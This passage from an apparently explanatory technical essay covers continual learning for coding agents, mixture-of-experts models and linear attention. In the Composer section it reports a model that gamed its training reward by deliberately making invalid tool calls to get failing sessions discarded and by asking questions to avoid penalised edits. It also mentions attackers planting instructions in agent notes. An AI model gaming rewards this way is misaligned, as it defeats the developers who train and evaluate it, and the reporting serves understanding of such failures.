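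| The passage and text written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and SEAL's self-edits | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone achieved almost nothing, so training on Monday's note alone might not help on Friday. The model would probably need the same lesson in several forms, for example that the tests share a database, that running them in parallel causes random failures, and that a random failure doesn't prove there is a bug.

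SEAL also learned to choose its own training settings for visual puzzles. Its self-edits led to correct answers 72.5% of the time, up from 20% before it had practised writing them. But that test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers chose because a small model could solve them with the right settings. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) lets the model write its own templates for self-edits.

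Even with SEAL, a model's accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell as it was updated on new ones. SEAL is also slow to train, because testing each self-edit means training and questioning a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds with 50 passages and five self-edits per passage would take about four to six hours if the tests ran one at a time. And each passage needs questions with known answers, which an agent's ordinary work doesn't provide.

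### A product that updates its weights from use

The company Cursor already trains Composer, a coding model, on what users do with it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and uses reinforcement learning to adjust all the weights. It then checks the new version for regressions and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor described it in March 2026, according to a course by Daily Dose of Data Science.

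In a comparison conducted with real users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The gains are modest, but they come from real work rather than laboratory exercises.

Composer also learned some unwanted behaviors from the training. Cursor initially discarded sessions that contained an invalid tool call, so the model learned to avoid the penalty by deliberately making one when it was likely to fail. Later, it began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues corrected the rewards in both cases.

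Composer probably wouldn't retain Monday's discovery, because all users share the same updated model and one company's test setting is a tiny part of the billions of tokens used to update it. Cursor says it is exploring versions for particular organisations. For now, Cursor has sped up the process Jerry Tworek complains about, in which the company collects the failures and retrains the model.

Separate weights for every customer would be expensive. A provider can normally process many customers' requests together because they all use the same weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that personal weights would prevent this, but that some companies might still pay for a model trained on their code and internal documents, because a senior engineer can cost over $200,000 a year. Small adapters would be cheaper to store than full sets of weights. Titans and Nested Learning,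 two designs from Google, build weight updates into the network itself.

### Are notes enough?

The agent needs only a note to remember the test setting. But an engineer who had spent Monday morning on the same problem might also have become better at telling a real bug from a badly isolated test. That skill could help in another company's code, where the note would be useless or even wrong.

The essay gives an argument close to Nathan Lambert's case for scaling: aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, so AI may not have to learn as brains do. A capable model with a large context and good retrieval might be enough. Dario Amodei's optimism about continual learning and Dwarkesh Patel's doubts depend partly on whether this is true.

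Lin and colleagues think retrieval works better for facts than for reasoning or coding, where it is hard to know which past episode to look up. The essay adds that in-context learning probably recombines concepts the model already has, while training could form new ones. It also points out that people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories of events, still get better at tasks such as tracing a shape in a mirror. So human skill can improve without anything resembling a note, though this doesn't prove that notes can't support skill in a machine.

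The evidence so far suggests that notes can hold at least some skills. Guan and colleagues found that written skills were most useful for repeatable procedures, which are skills in the ordinary sense. The weak results on codebases and poker suggest that notes and context miss something, but Asawa and colleagues didn't test whether weight updates would do better. When Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues directly compared weight updates with replaying experience in the context, the updates added little to what replay had already achieved.

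The evidence for weight updates is weak so far. Sparse memory training and most of the SEAL experiments taught models facts, which notes already handle well. Composer did improve at a skill, but it learned from billions of tokens rather than one morning's work. A better test would give two copies of an agent the same months of experience. One copy would only keep notes, while the other would also update its weights. Both would then try unfamiliar problems that no stored procedure fits.

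### Why developers may want frozen weights

Safety tests done before a model's release might no longer be valid if the model changes afterwards. The computer scientist Yejin Choi gave this warning at Davos in January 2026, according to the publication Transformer. Malicious users could also teach a model to behave badly if it learned from everyone who gave it feedback.

The change could be hard to notice. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives the example of a model that has learned to refuse requests involving deception. If later training changes what the model treats as deception, it might stop refusing some of those requests, even though nobody has changed the rule. Cursor addresses this by testing every new version before releasing it. That is manageable for one shared model, but much harder if thousands of customers each have their own.

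Notes also change an agent's behavior after it has been tested, and an attacker could plant a harmful instruction in them. But if the line about running tests one at a time causes trouble, an engineer can find and delete it. Removing the same lesson from the weights without disturbing anything else is much harder.

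## Do mixture-of-experts models beat dense ones?

A dense model uses all of its weights for every token it writes. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only a small share of them for each token, so a developer can make it much bigger without adding much computation per token. An MoE usually beats a dense model that uses the same amount of computation per token, but their performance is much closer when they have the same total number of weights. The extra weights seem to help more with remembering facts than with reasoning.

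### How the router picks experts

An ordinary transformer layer has one feed-forward network, which processes every token. An MoE layer keeps attention as it was but replaces that network with several, called experts, and adds a small matrix of weights called the router. The router multiplies a token's vector x by this matrix to get a score s for each expert. The layer then runs only the k experts with the highest scores. Softmax turns their scores into shares g, and the layer adds up the experts' outputs in those proportions:

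gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (sum of exp(sⱼ) over the k chosen experts)

y = sum of gᵢ · FFNᵢ(x) over the k chosen experts

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The first two experts get shares of 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer doesn't run the other two. Each MoE layer does this separately for every token, so two words in the same sentence can go through different experts.

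Training can easily get stuck using a few favourites. An expert with high scores early on receives more tokens, so it gets more training, which can raise its scores further. Developers therefore add a load-balancing penalty to the training loss. A common version, from Google's Switch Transformer, is

n × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ)

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. With four experts, the penalty is 1 if the layer uses them equally and 4 if every token goes to the same one. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, multiply their load-balancing penalty by 0.01 so that predicting text remains the main goal.

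### The arithmetic for MiniMax M2

MiniMax M2, an open model from the Chinese company MiniMax, has about 230 billion parameters and uses about 10 billion of them for each token, or 4.3%. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition, not counting the comparisons between tokens in attention. This gives:

| | Dense model, 10 billion | MiniMax M2 | Dense model, 230 billion |
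|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 10 billion | 10 billion | 230 billion |
| Operations per token | 20 billion | 20 billion | 460 billion |
| Memory for weights, at one byte each | 10 GB | 230 GB | 230 GB |

M2 therefore needs about as much computation as the small dense model and as much memory as the large one. The system has to keep every expert in memory because the next token might use any of them.

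This can be a good trade even on a desktop. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, that runs on two Mac Studio computers with up to 512 GB of memory each. At one byte per parameter, the weights fill most of that memory. Each computer's chip can read 1.2 TB per second, so reading the 42 GB of active parameters takes 35 milliseconds. A dense model of the same size would have to read all 816 GB, which would take 680 milliseconds.

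The advantage is smaller on a server that handles many conversations at once. Different tokens use different experts, so a large batch may use nearly all of them, and the chips then have to read most of the weights.

Leading developers have mostly accepted this trade-off. Nakamura and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro among the flagship models of 2024 and 2025 that use MoE. According to Raschka, MiniMax's earlier M1 had 456 billion parameters, with 46 billion active. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, uses about 5% of its weights per token. Two weeks later, Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. A dense model of that size would need about 24 times as much computation per token as Muse Spark Open,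 so Mistral Large 4 is almost certainly an MoE, as its predecessor was.

### Equal in what?

The popularity of MoE models shows that they are economical, but to judge whether they are better than dense models, a developer first has to decide what to hold equal.

M2 should outperform a dense model with the same number of active parameters, because it has 23 times as many weights for the same computation per token. It should do worse than a dense model of 230 billion parameters trained on the same text, because it uses only 1/23 as much computation per token.

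Holding training compute equal changes the contest again. Training takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass, so its total cost is roughly

6 × active parameters × training tokens

With the compute needed to train the large dense model, a developer could therefore train M2 on 23 times as many tokens. But there may not be that much good text, and if both models must use the same data, the developer has to train the MoE on it repeatedly.

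A mixture-of-experts model can look better or worse than a dense one depending on whether they are compared by computation or memory. DeepSeekMoE had 16 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active, and matched a dense model with 7 billion parameters trained on the same amount of data. It needed about a third of the computation per token but more than twice the memory.

In *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, Xuyang Li and colleagues (2025) set out to compare MoE and dense models with equal total parameters, training compute and data. They first looked for good MoE designs, so that a poor one wouldn't decide the result. They then varied the activation rate, the share of parameters the model uses for each token, from 8.7% to 58%. Finally, they trained the MoE models on the same data more than once, so that they wouldn't need more text than the dense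 ones. They trained nearly 200 models of about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 of about 7 billion.

The best activation rate was about 20% at both sizes. Among the smaller models, those with rates between roughly 15% and 48% predicted text better than a dense model with the same total size and training compute. The best MoE's error was 0.0064 bits per character lower than that dense model's, and only 0.0049 higher than that of a dense model trained with almost twice the compute. But the MoE was trained on 4.6 times as many tokens as the dense model with equal compute, because it used fewer weights for each token.

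Rereading the data cost the MoE models only a little accuracy in predicting text, and the best ones still beat the dense models. This is the fully equal comparison, and it supports the paper's title. The results on benchmarks were less clear:

| | Dense, about twice the compute | MoE, new data | MoE, reused data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 31.3% | 32.9% | 24.6% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 13.3% | 15.5% | 11.2% |

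Trained on enough new data, the MoE beat the dense model on 12 of the 16 reported benchmarks with about half the training compute. The dense model's extra compute put the MoE at a disadvantage, but it also means Li and colleagues haven't shown that the MoE is better on these benchmarks under fully equal conditions. The MoE trained on reused data scored about as well as random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions. After fine-tuning on example answers, however, it did better than both other models.

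The best rate may not stay at 20% as models grow. Samira Abnar and colleagues found earlier that larger models should use a smaller share of their parameters. Li and colleagues suspect that those models hadn't trained for long enough, but they didn't test models above 7 billion parameters.

M2 and Muse Spark Open activate 4% and 5% of their parameters, far below the range in which the MoE models won. If the result held at their size, a dense model with as many parameters and the same training budget would outperform them. It would also need roughly 20 times as much computation per token, which matters a lot to a company whose agents make hundreds of calls per task. Li and colleagues equalised training budgets, but a developer also has to pay to run the model.

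### More memory than reasoning

In 2024, Samy Jelassi and colleagues reported in *Mixture of Parrots* that adding experts improves memorisation more than reasoning. They also proved that experts below a certain width cannot solve some graph problems, however many are added, although a slightly wider dense model can.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the difference more systematically the following year. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens, varying the network's width and the number of experts used per token (2, 4, 8 or 16). With those two held fixed, adding experts steadily improved the models' text prediction and their answers to trivia questions. It improved their school mathematics only up to a point, after which their mathematics got worse even though their text prediction kept improving.

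The number of active parameters also mattered. Models that used little computation per token did better at mathematics when they had more experts to choose from, but among models that used more, the denser ones did better. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained models on Python code and tested them on programming problems. For an agent that repairs software, a weakness in programming is more worrying than one in school mathematics.

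Nakamura and colleagues offer two explanations. Reasoning may need more computation per token. It may also need more training per parameter, and adding experts leaves fewer training tokens for each one. If a layer uses two of its eight experts for each token, an average expert processes a quarter of the 125 billion training tokens, or about 31 billion. If it uses two of 256, that falls to about 1 billion.

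Mathematics scores were highest at around 20 training tokens per parameter, including inactive parameters. For 125 billion tokens, that is about 6 billion parameters. A model the size of M2 would need 4.6 trillion tokens, which is feasible for large developers. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that more data could shift the best design towards more experts, even for reasoning. Their results therefore suggest that adding experts faster than data can harm reasoning, but don't prove that very large MoE models reason badly.

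The researchers then trained the models on school mathematics with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares a group of attempts at the same task. Separately, they had each model answer every question 128 times and took the most common answer. Both methods raised scores, but models with too many experts still did worse than they should have. But changing the learning rate or the initial weights could produce a similar gap between memory and reasoning, so the number of experts isn't the only possible cause.

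### Why reinforcement learning can collapse

MoE models cause another problem when developers train agents by trial and error. Suppose a layer has room for one more expert, and the top two remaining candidates have scores of 1.001 and 1.000. A tiny rounding error can reverse their order and send the token through a different expert. In a dense model, a rounding error that small usually has only a small effect.

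Such errors are common because developers normally use one program to generate a model's attempts and another to calculate the weight changes. The two programs may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems in one program and ran the same text through the other. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

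The weights also change during training. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, found that a single update changed about 10% of the experts the same model used for the same text. This causes trouble because GRPO often learns from attempts that a slightly older version of the model wrote. To correct for this, it calculates a ratio for every token:

ratio = probability of the token now / probability when the model wrote it

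If a token's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the ratio is 0.5, and GRPO treats this as a large change in the model's behaviour. But in an MoE, the probability may have fallen only because the token went through a different expert. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains that differences between the two programs and changes in the weights can both disrupt routing this way, which makes the correction less reliable.

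In one run by Ma and colleagues, ordinary GRPO collapsed after 60 steps. By then, the two programs' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for one token in ten.

### Ways to keep training stable

Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team replaced the ratio for each token with a single ratio for the whole response. Their method, GSPO, takes the geometric mean of the token ratios, so ratios of 0.5 at one token and 2 at another cancel out. It then ignores any response whose ratio is too far from 1. The team reported stable training and used GSPO for its Qwen3 models.

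Ignoring whole responses might be enough to make GSPO work, so the averaging may not be the reason it does. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes a test on the same MoE in which GSPO learned almost as well without using the ratio to weight its updates.

Ma and colleagues tried to remove the mismatch itself. Their method, Rollout Routing Replay (R3), records which experts the model used to generate each token and makes the training program use the same ones. This reduced the disagreement between the two programs to nearly the level of a dense model and slowed training by only 3.45%. They also tested R3 on an agent that repairs software. With ordinary GRPO, training collapsed after about 90 steps, and the agent solved 31.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs. With R3, training remained stable and the agent solved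 38.6%.

Forcing the old choices on the model has the drawback that if the router would now pick a different expert, that expert gets no training from the token. *PR2* (2026) raises this concern and tries to predict the router's next choices instead of reusing the old ones. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) also argues that replaying old routes limits how well the router can adapt, and adjusts the training to account for changes in routing.

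*Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does not constrain the router, but discards the 8% of responses whose use of experts has changed most. It combines this with truncated importance sampling (TIS), an existing method that corrects for differences in token probabilities and caps the correction. When generation and training ran independently, the combination averaged 65.4% on two sets of competition mathematics problems, compared with 60.9% for R3 and 59.9% for TIS alone. R3 was slightly better on a set of logic puzzles.

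Researchers haven't settled on the best method. Ma and colleagues found that R3 beat TIS, while Jin and colleagues found the reverse whenever generation and training alternated. Most of these experiments used versions of the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is small by current standards. Reinforcement learning has worked on larger MoE models, though, such as DeepSeek-R1.

### Dense or MoE for training an agent?

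Verma compared a dense model of 14 billion parameters with the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B for agent training on eight H100 processors. The MoE uses less than a quarter as many parameters per token and has room to store more knowledge. The dense model needs less than half the memory, trains more predictably and works with standard tools. Verma recommends the dense model by default, and the MoE only when a developer needs its extra capacity and can put in the work to keep it stable.

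This is useful advice for a small team, but it isn't based on a direct comparison of two finished agents. Verma's main evidence about the MoE comes from mathematics tasks. One GRPO run collapsed at step 10, although a later, short run stayed stable. With GSPO, accuracy stayed near 1.2% at first but reached 29.7% by step 20.

Verma also tried freezing the router, which prevented collapse but limited how much the model improved, and adding random noise to the router's input, which kept it from relying on a few experts. Four attempts to generate responses with compressed weights failed to start, two of them because splitting the experts across processors left pieces of a size the software couldn't handle.

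Training a dense model can also fail. Verma tried to train a 14-billion-parameter dense model to fix bugs in whole repositories. One attempt collapsed, and later runs were stable but didn't learn. Ma and colleagues trained a 30B-A3B agent with R3, and it did get better at fixing such bugs, but the two projects are too different for a fair comparison.

### Could separate experts prevent forgetting?

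If a model keeps its knowledge in many experts, it might be easy to update some and leave the rest alone. Jin and colleagues show that a token gives no direct training signal to experts that don't process it. Training a model on Monday's discovery about the shared test database would therefore leave many experts unchanged. A developer could go further by freezing all the old experts and adding a new one for the company's code.

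There are good reasons to doubt this would be enough to prevent catastrophic forgetting. Every token still passes through attention and the router, so training would have to leave those unchanged too. But if the router stays the same, it may not send the right tokens to the new expert, and if it changes, it may send tokens from old tasks to the wrong experts.

Li and colleagues note that even in leading MoE models, researchers haven't clearly observed experts specialising in particular kinds of knowledge. Load balancing encourages the model to use all of its experts on ordinary text, so the ones that process a session about software tests may also process French and algebra.

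The closest evidence on forgetting comes from the memory layers that Lin's team at Meta tested, which select a few slots for each token much as a router selects experts. The team still had to avoid updating slots that the model also used for ordinary text. An expert is far larger than one of these slots, so choosing which experts to update would probably be too crude. Ma's and Jin's teams don't settle the question with their reinforcement-learning experiments, because they measured how well the models learned and not what they forgot.

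### What an agent gains

MoE does let an agent use a large model with less computation. The booking agent that made fifty calls had to process about 50,000 tokens when its cache worked. M2 would need about one quadrillion operations for this, while a dense model of the same total size would need 23 quadrillion. These figures again leave out the comparisons between tokens. A company could use the savings to attempt the repair several times and keep a version that passes the tests, or to run a larger model than it could otherwise afford.

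The agent would still need a note to remember the test database, because its router and experts are frozen like the rest of the model's weights. M2's experts also don't reduce the memory needed to store a long history or the compute needed to search it, because the model still uses full attention.

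## How does linear attention work, and what does it give up?

Linear attention replaces the KV cache with a matrix that stays the same size however long the text becomes. With mixture-of-experts alone, the cache still grows with the text. But the matrix blends together everything the model has read, so the model can no longer look up each earlier token exactly. Some versions can also follow a long series of changes in one forward pass, which theorists believe a standard transformer can't do.

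### Regrouping the multiplication

Written out for the output oₜ of one head at token t, the formula for full attention is

oₜ = Σ exp(qₜ·kᵢ/√d) vᵢ / Σ exp(qₜ·kᵢ/√d)

Both sums run over every token i up to t. Because the exponential depends on the query and the key together, the head can't combine old keys and values before the query is available. The system therefore has to store every old key and value.

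Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential with φ(qₜ)·φ(kᵢ), where φ is a feature map, a function that transforms each vector separately. The top of the fraction then becomes

Σ vᵢ (φ(kᵢ)·φ(qₜ)) = (Σ vᵢ φ(kᵢ)ᵀ) φ(qₜ)

The two sides are equal for the same reason that (ab)c equals a(bc). But the bracket on the right doesn't contain the query, so the head can add it up as it reads and throw the individual keys and values away. Writing k and q for the transformed vectors, this gives

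Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜqₜ

The term vₜkₜᵀ is a matrix of the products of each entry of the value with each entry of the key. S is the running total of these matrices, and the model reads from it by multiplying it by a query. The original version also divides the output by a second running total so that the weights sum to 1.

Linear attention is faster than full attention, but it computes a different function. Matching full attention's exponential exactly would take a feature map with infinitely many entries, so Katharopoulos and colleagues used a simple function that keeps every entry positive. They reported similar performance to ordinary transformers on images and speech, and up to 4,000 times the speed when generating very long sequences. On language, the plain version did much worse than full attention.

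A network that updates a fixed-size state at each token is a recurrent network, hence the paper's title. Unlike older recurrent networks, linear attention doesn't have to process a training text strictly in order. It can split the text into chunks, compare the tokens within each chunk in parallel, and carry information from one chunk to the next in S.

### How much memory it saves

Suppose a linear attention head has queries, keys and values with 128 entries each. Its state is a 128 × 128 matrix, or 16,384 numbers. A KV cache stores 256 numbers per token (a key and a value), so it reaches the same size after 64 tokens.

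| Tokens read | KV cache, one head | Linear state, one head | Cache compared with state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16,384 numbers | 16,384 numbers | Equal |
| 50,000 | 12.8 million | 16,384 | About 780 times larger |
| 1,000,000 | 256 million | 16,384 | About 15,600 times larger |

The middle row is the length of the booking agent's last prompt. The work of reading the state also stays constant.

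Linear attention saves somewhat less memory in real models because many transformers let several heads share keys and values. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that a full-attention layer with shared keys and values needs 128 MiB for a text of about 32,000 tokens, while the linear layer in their model needs 1.05 MiB.

### Why plain addition blurs

Suppose the booking agent has to remember when an appointment starts and which room it is in. To keep the numbers small, let the keys have two entries and the values one. The head stores the start, 9 o'clock, under the key (1, 0) and room 5 under the key (0, 1), so the state is

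S = 9·(1, 0) + 5·(0, 1) = (9, 5)

A query of (1, 0) returns 9 and a query of (0, 1) returns 5. Both are exact because the keys are at right angles. Their dot product is zero, so reading one value picks up nothing from the other.

No third key can be at right angles to both. If the head stores a duration of 1 hour under the key (0.6, 0.8), the state becomes (9.6, 5.8). Reading it then gives 9.6 for the start, 5.8 for the room and 10.4 for the duration, instead of 9, 5 and 1. Keys with 128 entries allow at most 128 directions at right angles to one another, as Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) point out in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*. If the keys pointed in random directions, the interference would typically be as strong as the stored value after about 128 associations, and three times as strong after about 1,150.

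Full attention also compares overlapping keys, but softmax amplifies the differences between them. A key that scores 10 points higher than another gets about 22,000 times the weight. According to *Hybrid Associative Memories* (2026), this sharpening greatly reduces the interference, but full attention needs a cache that keeps growing.

Plain addition also fails when a fact changes, even if the keys don't overlap. If the user moves the appointment from 9 to 14 o'clock, the head adds 14 under the same key. The state goes from (9, 5) to (23, 5), so the head now returns 23 as the appointment time. The original version, which makes the weights sum to 1, would return the average, 11.5. A KV cache would keep 9 and 14 as separate entries, so the model could use the later one.

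### Decay and the delta rule

One remedy is decay, also known as gating. Before each write, the head multiplies the whole state by a number α between 0 and 1, which it calculates from the current token:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

Mamba-2, a state-space model, uses this update. State-space models came from equations for physical systems that change continuously, but like linear attention, they compress the past into a fixed-size state. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) includes them in the linear-attention family.

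Decay clears out old material, but it weakens everything equally. If α were always 0.99, a stored value would lose half its strength in 69 tokens. At 0.9999, halving would take 6,931 tokens, which is still far less than the booking agent's 50,000. The network can learn to keep α very close to 1 when it processes something important, such as the user's remark about exported files. But to preserve the remark, it would have to keep α close to 1 for the rest of the job, and unneeded material would then accumulate.

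Schlag and colleagues' alternative is the delta rule, which changes only what the head has stored under the current key. The head first reads the old value, Sₜ₋₁kₜ, and then adds the difference between the new value and the old one:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The head calculates β, the strength of the write, from the current token. With β = 1 and a key of length 1, the new value completely replaces the old one. When the appointment moves from 9 to 14, the head reads the old value, 9, subtracts it from 14, and adds the difference, 5, to what is stored.

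Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined the two methods in Gated DeltaNet:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. With α = 1, this is the delta rule, and with α near 0 the head clears its memory, which is useful when the subject changes. Starting from (9, 5), the methods handle the new appointment time as follows:

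| Update | Start (should be 14) | Room (should be 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 23 | 5 |
| Decay, α = 0.5 | 18.5 | 2.5 |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | 14 | 5 |
| Both, α = 0.5 and β = 1 | 14 | 2.5 |

Most linear-attention layers in Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear use this combined rule or a refinement of it, according to Raschka.

The delta rule is also one step of online learning, in which a system updates itself after every example. The state S works like the weights of a tiny network that takes a key as input and should output the matching value. Its error on the newest pair is ½‖Sk − v‖², and the gradient is (Sk − v)kᵀ. Moving S against the gradient with a learning rate of β gives the delta rule.

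Like a neural network, the state can lose old pairs when it learns new ones. If the head stores the 1-hour duration under the overlapping key (0.6, 0.8), the delta rule makes the duration exactly right but changes the start from 14 to 7.16 and the room from 5 to −4.12. This is catastrophic forgetting on a small scale, and the head can't rehearse the old pairs because it hasn't kept them. What the state learns is also temporary, because the state normally starts from zero in a new session and the weights that produce the keys, values, α and β stay fixed after training.

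### How much a fixed state can recall

No update rule can store unlimited text in a limited number of bits. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) prove in *Repeat After Me* that a model will fail to copy a random string more than half the time if the string contains more than about one bit beyond what the state can hold. At 16 bits per number, the state of the 128-wide head holds 262,144 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so the head could store at most about 16,800 of them. A full model can store more text than this because it has many such heads and ordinary text is more predictable than random tokens.

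Real layers recall much less than this. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) gave small models a list of random key-value pairs and then asked for the value paired with each key. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the models could recall about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state. Adding parameters without enlarging the state made little difference.

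At that rate, a head of width 128 could recall about 512 pairs, four times the number of directions it can hold at right angles to each other. It can exceed that number because the model only has to pick the right token from a list, so some blurring is tolerable. In the largest test, a single layer read 4,096 pairs in a context of about 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule without decay, recalled 3,442 of them, and plain linear attention 3,018.

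Plain addition did well here because every pair mattered and none changed, so there was nothing useful to erase. In a similar test, plain linear attention correctly copied 3,743 of 4,096 random tokens, while Kimi Delta Attention, which decays parts of the state at different rates, copied 1,988. But *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that plain linear attention did badly with 16 pairs, whatever the size of its state, while a gated version improved steadily as its state grew. The training set-up probably matters a lot.

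Yang and colleagues' tests are closer to ordinary reading. They hid a piece of information in a long text and asked models with 1.3 billion parameters to find it. The table gives their accuracy at about 4,000 tokens:

| Model | Passkey in repetitive text | Number in natural text | Long random code in natural text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 99.0% | 18.6% | 22.4% |
| Mamba-2 | 65.4% | 56.2% | 4.6% |
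| Gated DeltaNet | 91.4% | 92.2% | 27.6% |

The update rules explain much of this pattern. DeltaNet can't quickly clear its state, which hardly matters in repetitive text but is a serious weakness when every sentence adds new information. Mamba-2 clears its state but loses the passkey along with everything else. Gated DeltaNet is the best compromise, though its accuracy on numbers in natural text still dropped to 29.6% at 8,000 tokens.

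In 2024, Jelassi and colleagues found that transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba to learn to copy strings of up to 300 characters. After training on strings of up to 50 characters, Mamba failed on strings only slightly longer, while the transformers got worse gradually as length increased. Pretrained transformers were also much better at looking up numbers in a phone book, even though the Mamba models were better at predicting ordinary text.

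### Is the recall gap a training problem?

Lindqvist and Orvieto trained language models with about 340 million parameters to find out how much of this gap remains in newer designs. Linear and full attention predicted most tokens almost equally well. The linear models were clearly worse at completing a rare pair of tokens that had already appeared in the text, especially if the pair had appeared more than 500 tokens earlier. Such cases made up only 1.7% of the tokens, so an average over ordinary text can easily hide the weakness.

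The wording of a question can also hide the gap in recall between a transformer and linear attention. The researchers replaced the answer in a document with a different one, so the model had to rely on the document. When they asked the original trivia question, the transformer gave the new answer 16.4% of the time and Kimi Delta Attention 14.4%. When they instead prompted the models with the four words that preceded the answer in the document, the scores rose to 73.8% and 60.3%. The second test may be more relevant to coding agents, which often have to find the exact line where a name last appeared.

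Much of the weakness comes from training. After ordinary training, DeltaNet copied a 2,048-token passage with 56% accuracy, compared with 95.4% for the transformer. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet barely beat the 50% it could get by guessing from the preceding words. Further training on copying raised its copying accuracy to 99.8% without enlarging its state, but cut its accuracy at predicting text it hadn't just seen from 49.4% to 22.4%.

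A milder treatment worked better. In the last fifth of training, Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated some sentences within the text and gave extra weight to predictions that benefited from distant context. The linear models then matched a normally trained transformer at completing rare pairs from much earlier in the text, and lost only a little general accuracy. But the same treatment also improved the transformer, so the result doesn't prove that the two designs are equally good.

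Better training can help a model use its state, but the state is still limited. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) argues that decay and the delta rule likewise manage the state matrix better without enlarging it, and proposes a larger, three-dimensional state. An agent that compacts its history has to choose what to keep without knowing what will be useful later, and a linear layer has to do this at every token.

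### Following changes in a single pass

Recurrence has an advantage when the order of events matters. A transformer probably can't track five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps in a single forward pass, which is limited to TC⁰. A recurrent layer could update the cups' positions after each swap.

Early linear designs couldn't do this either. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that Mamba-style models have the same limit as transformers. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems et al., 2024) found that most early linear designs couldn't even check whether a string of arbitrary length had an odd number of 1s, because their layers could shrink or preserve what was in the state but couldn't reverse its sign.

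A layer that can multiply its state by a negative number needs only one number, h, to track whether a string has an odd or even count of 1s. h starts at 0, stays the same when the input is 0, and becomes 1 − h when the input is 1. For the string 1101, h goes from 0 to 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the final 1 means that the count is odd. If the layer can multiply h only by positive numbers, a long run of 1s makes h either grow without limit or approach a fixed value, and with finite precision, odd and even counts eventually become indistinguishable.

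The delta rule needs only a small change to gain this ability. Ignoring the new value, it multiplies the state by I − βkkᵀ, which scales whatever lies in the direction of k by 1 − β. If β can't exceed 1, the layer can erase that part but not reverse it. Grazzi and colleagues let β go up to 2. For the key (1, −1)/√2, the results are

β = 1: (7, 3) becomes (5, 5)

β = 2: (7, 3) becomes (3, 7)

An update at the old limit averages the contents of two cups, while an update at the new limit swaps them. Grazzi and colleagues showed that models with the wider range trained stably at 1.3 billion parameters. *Mamba-3* (2026) gains expressive power in a related way, by using complex numbers in its state updates.

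Merrill and colleagues compared a transformer, a version of Gated DeltaNet with the wider range, and a hybrid of the two on short programs. In one task, the program shuffled five variables and the model had to give the final value of one. The transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of shuffles grew, while the other two stayed nearly perfect. In another task, the model had to look up one entry in a list of 0s and 1s. The transformer and the hybrid were nearly perfect, but the purely linear model scored 67.6% on a list of 128, where guessing would get about half right.

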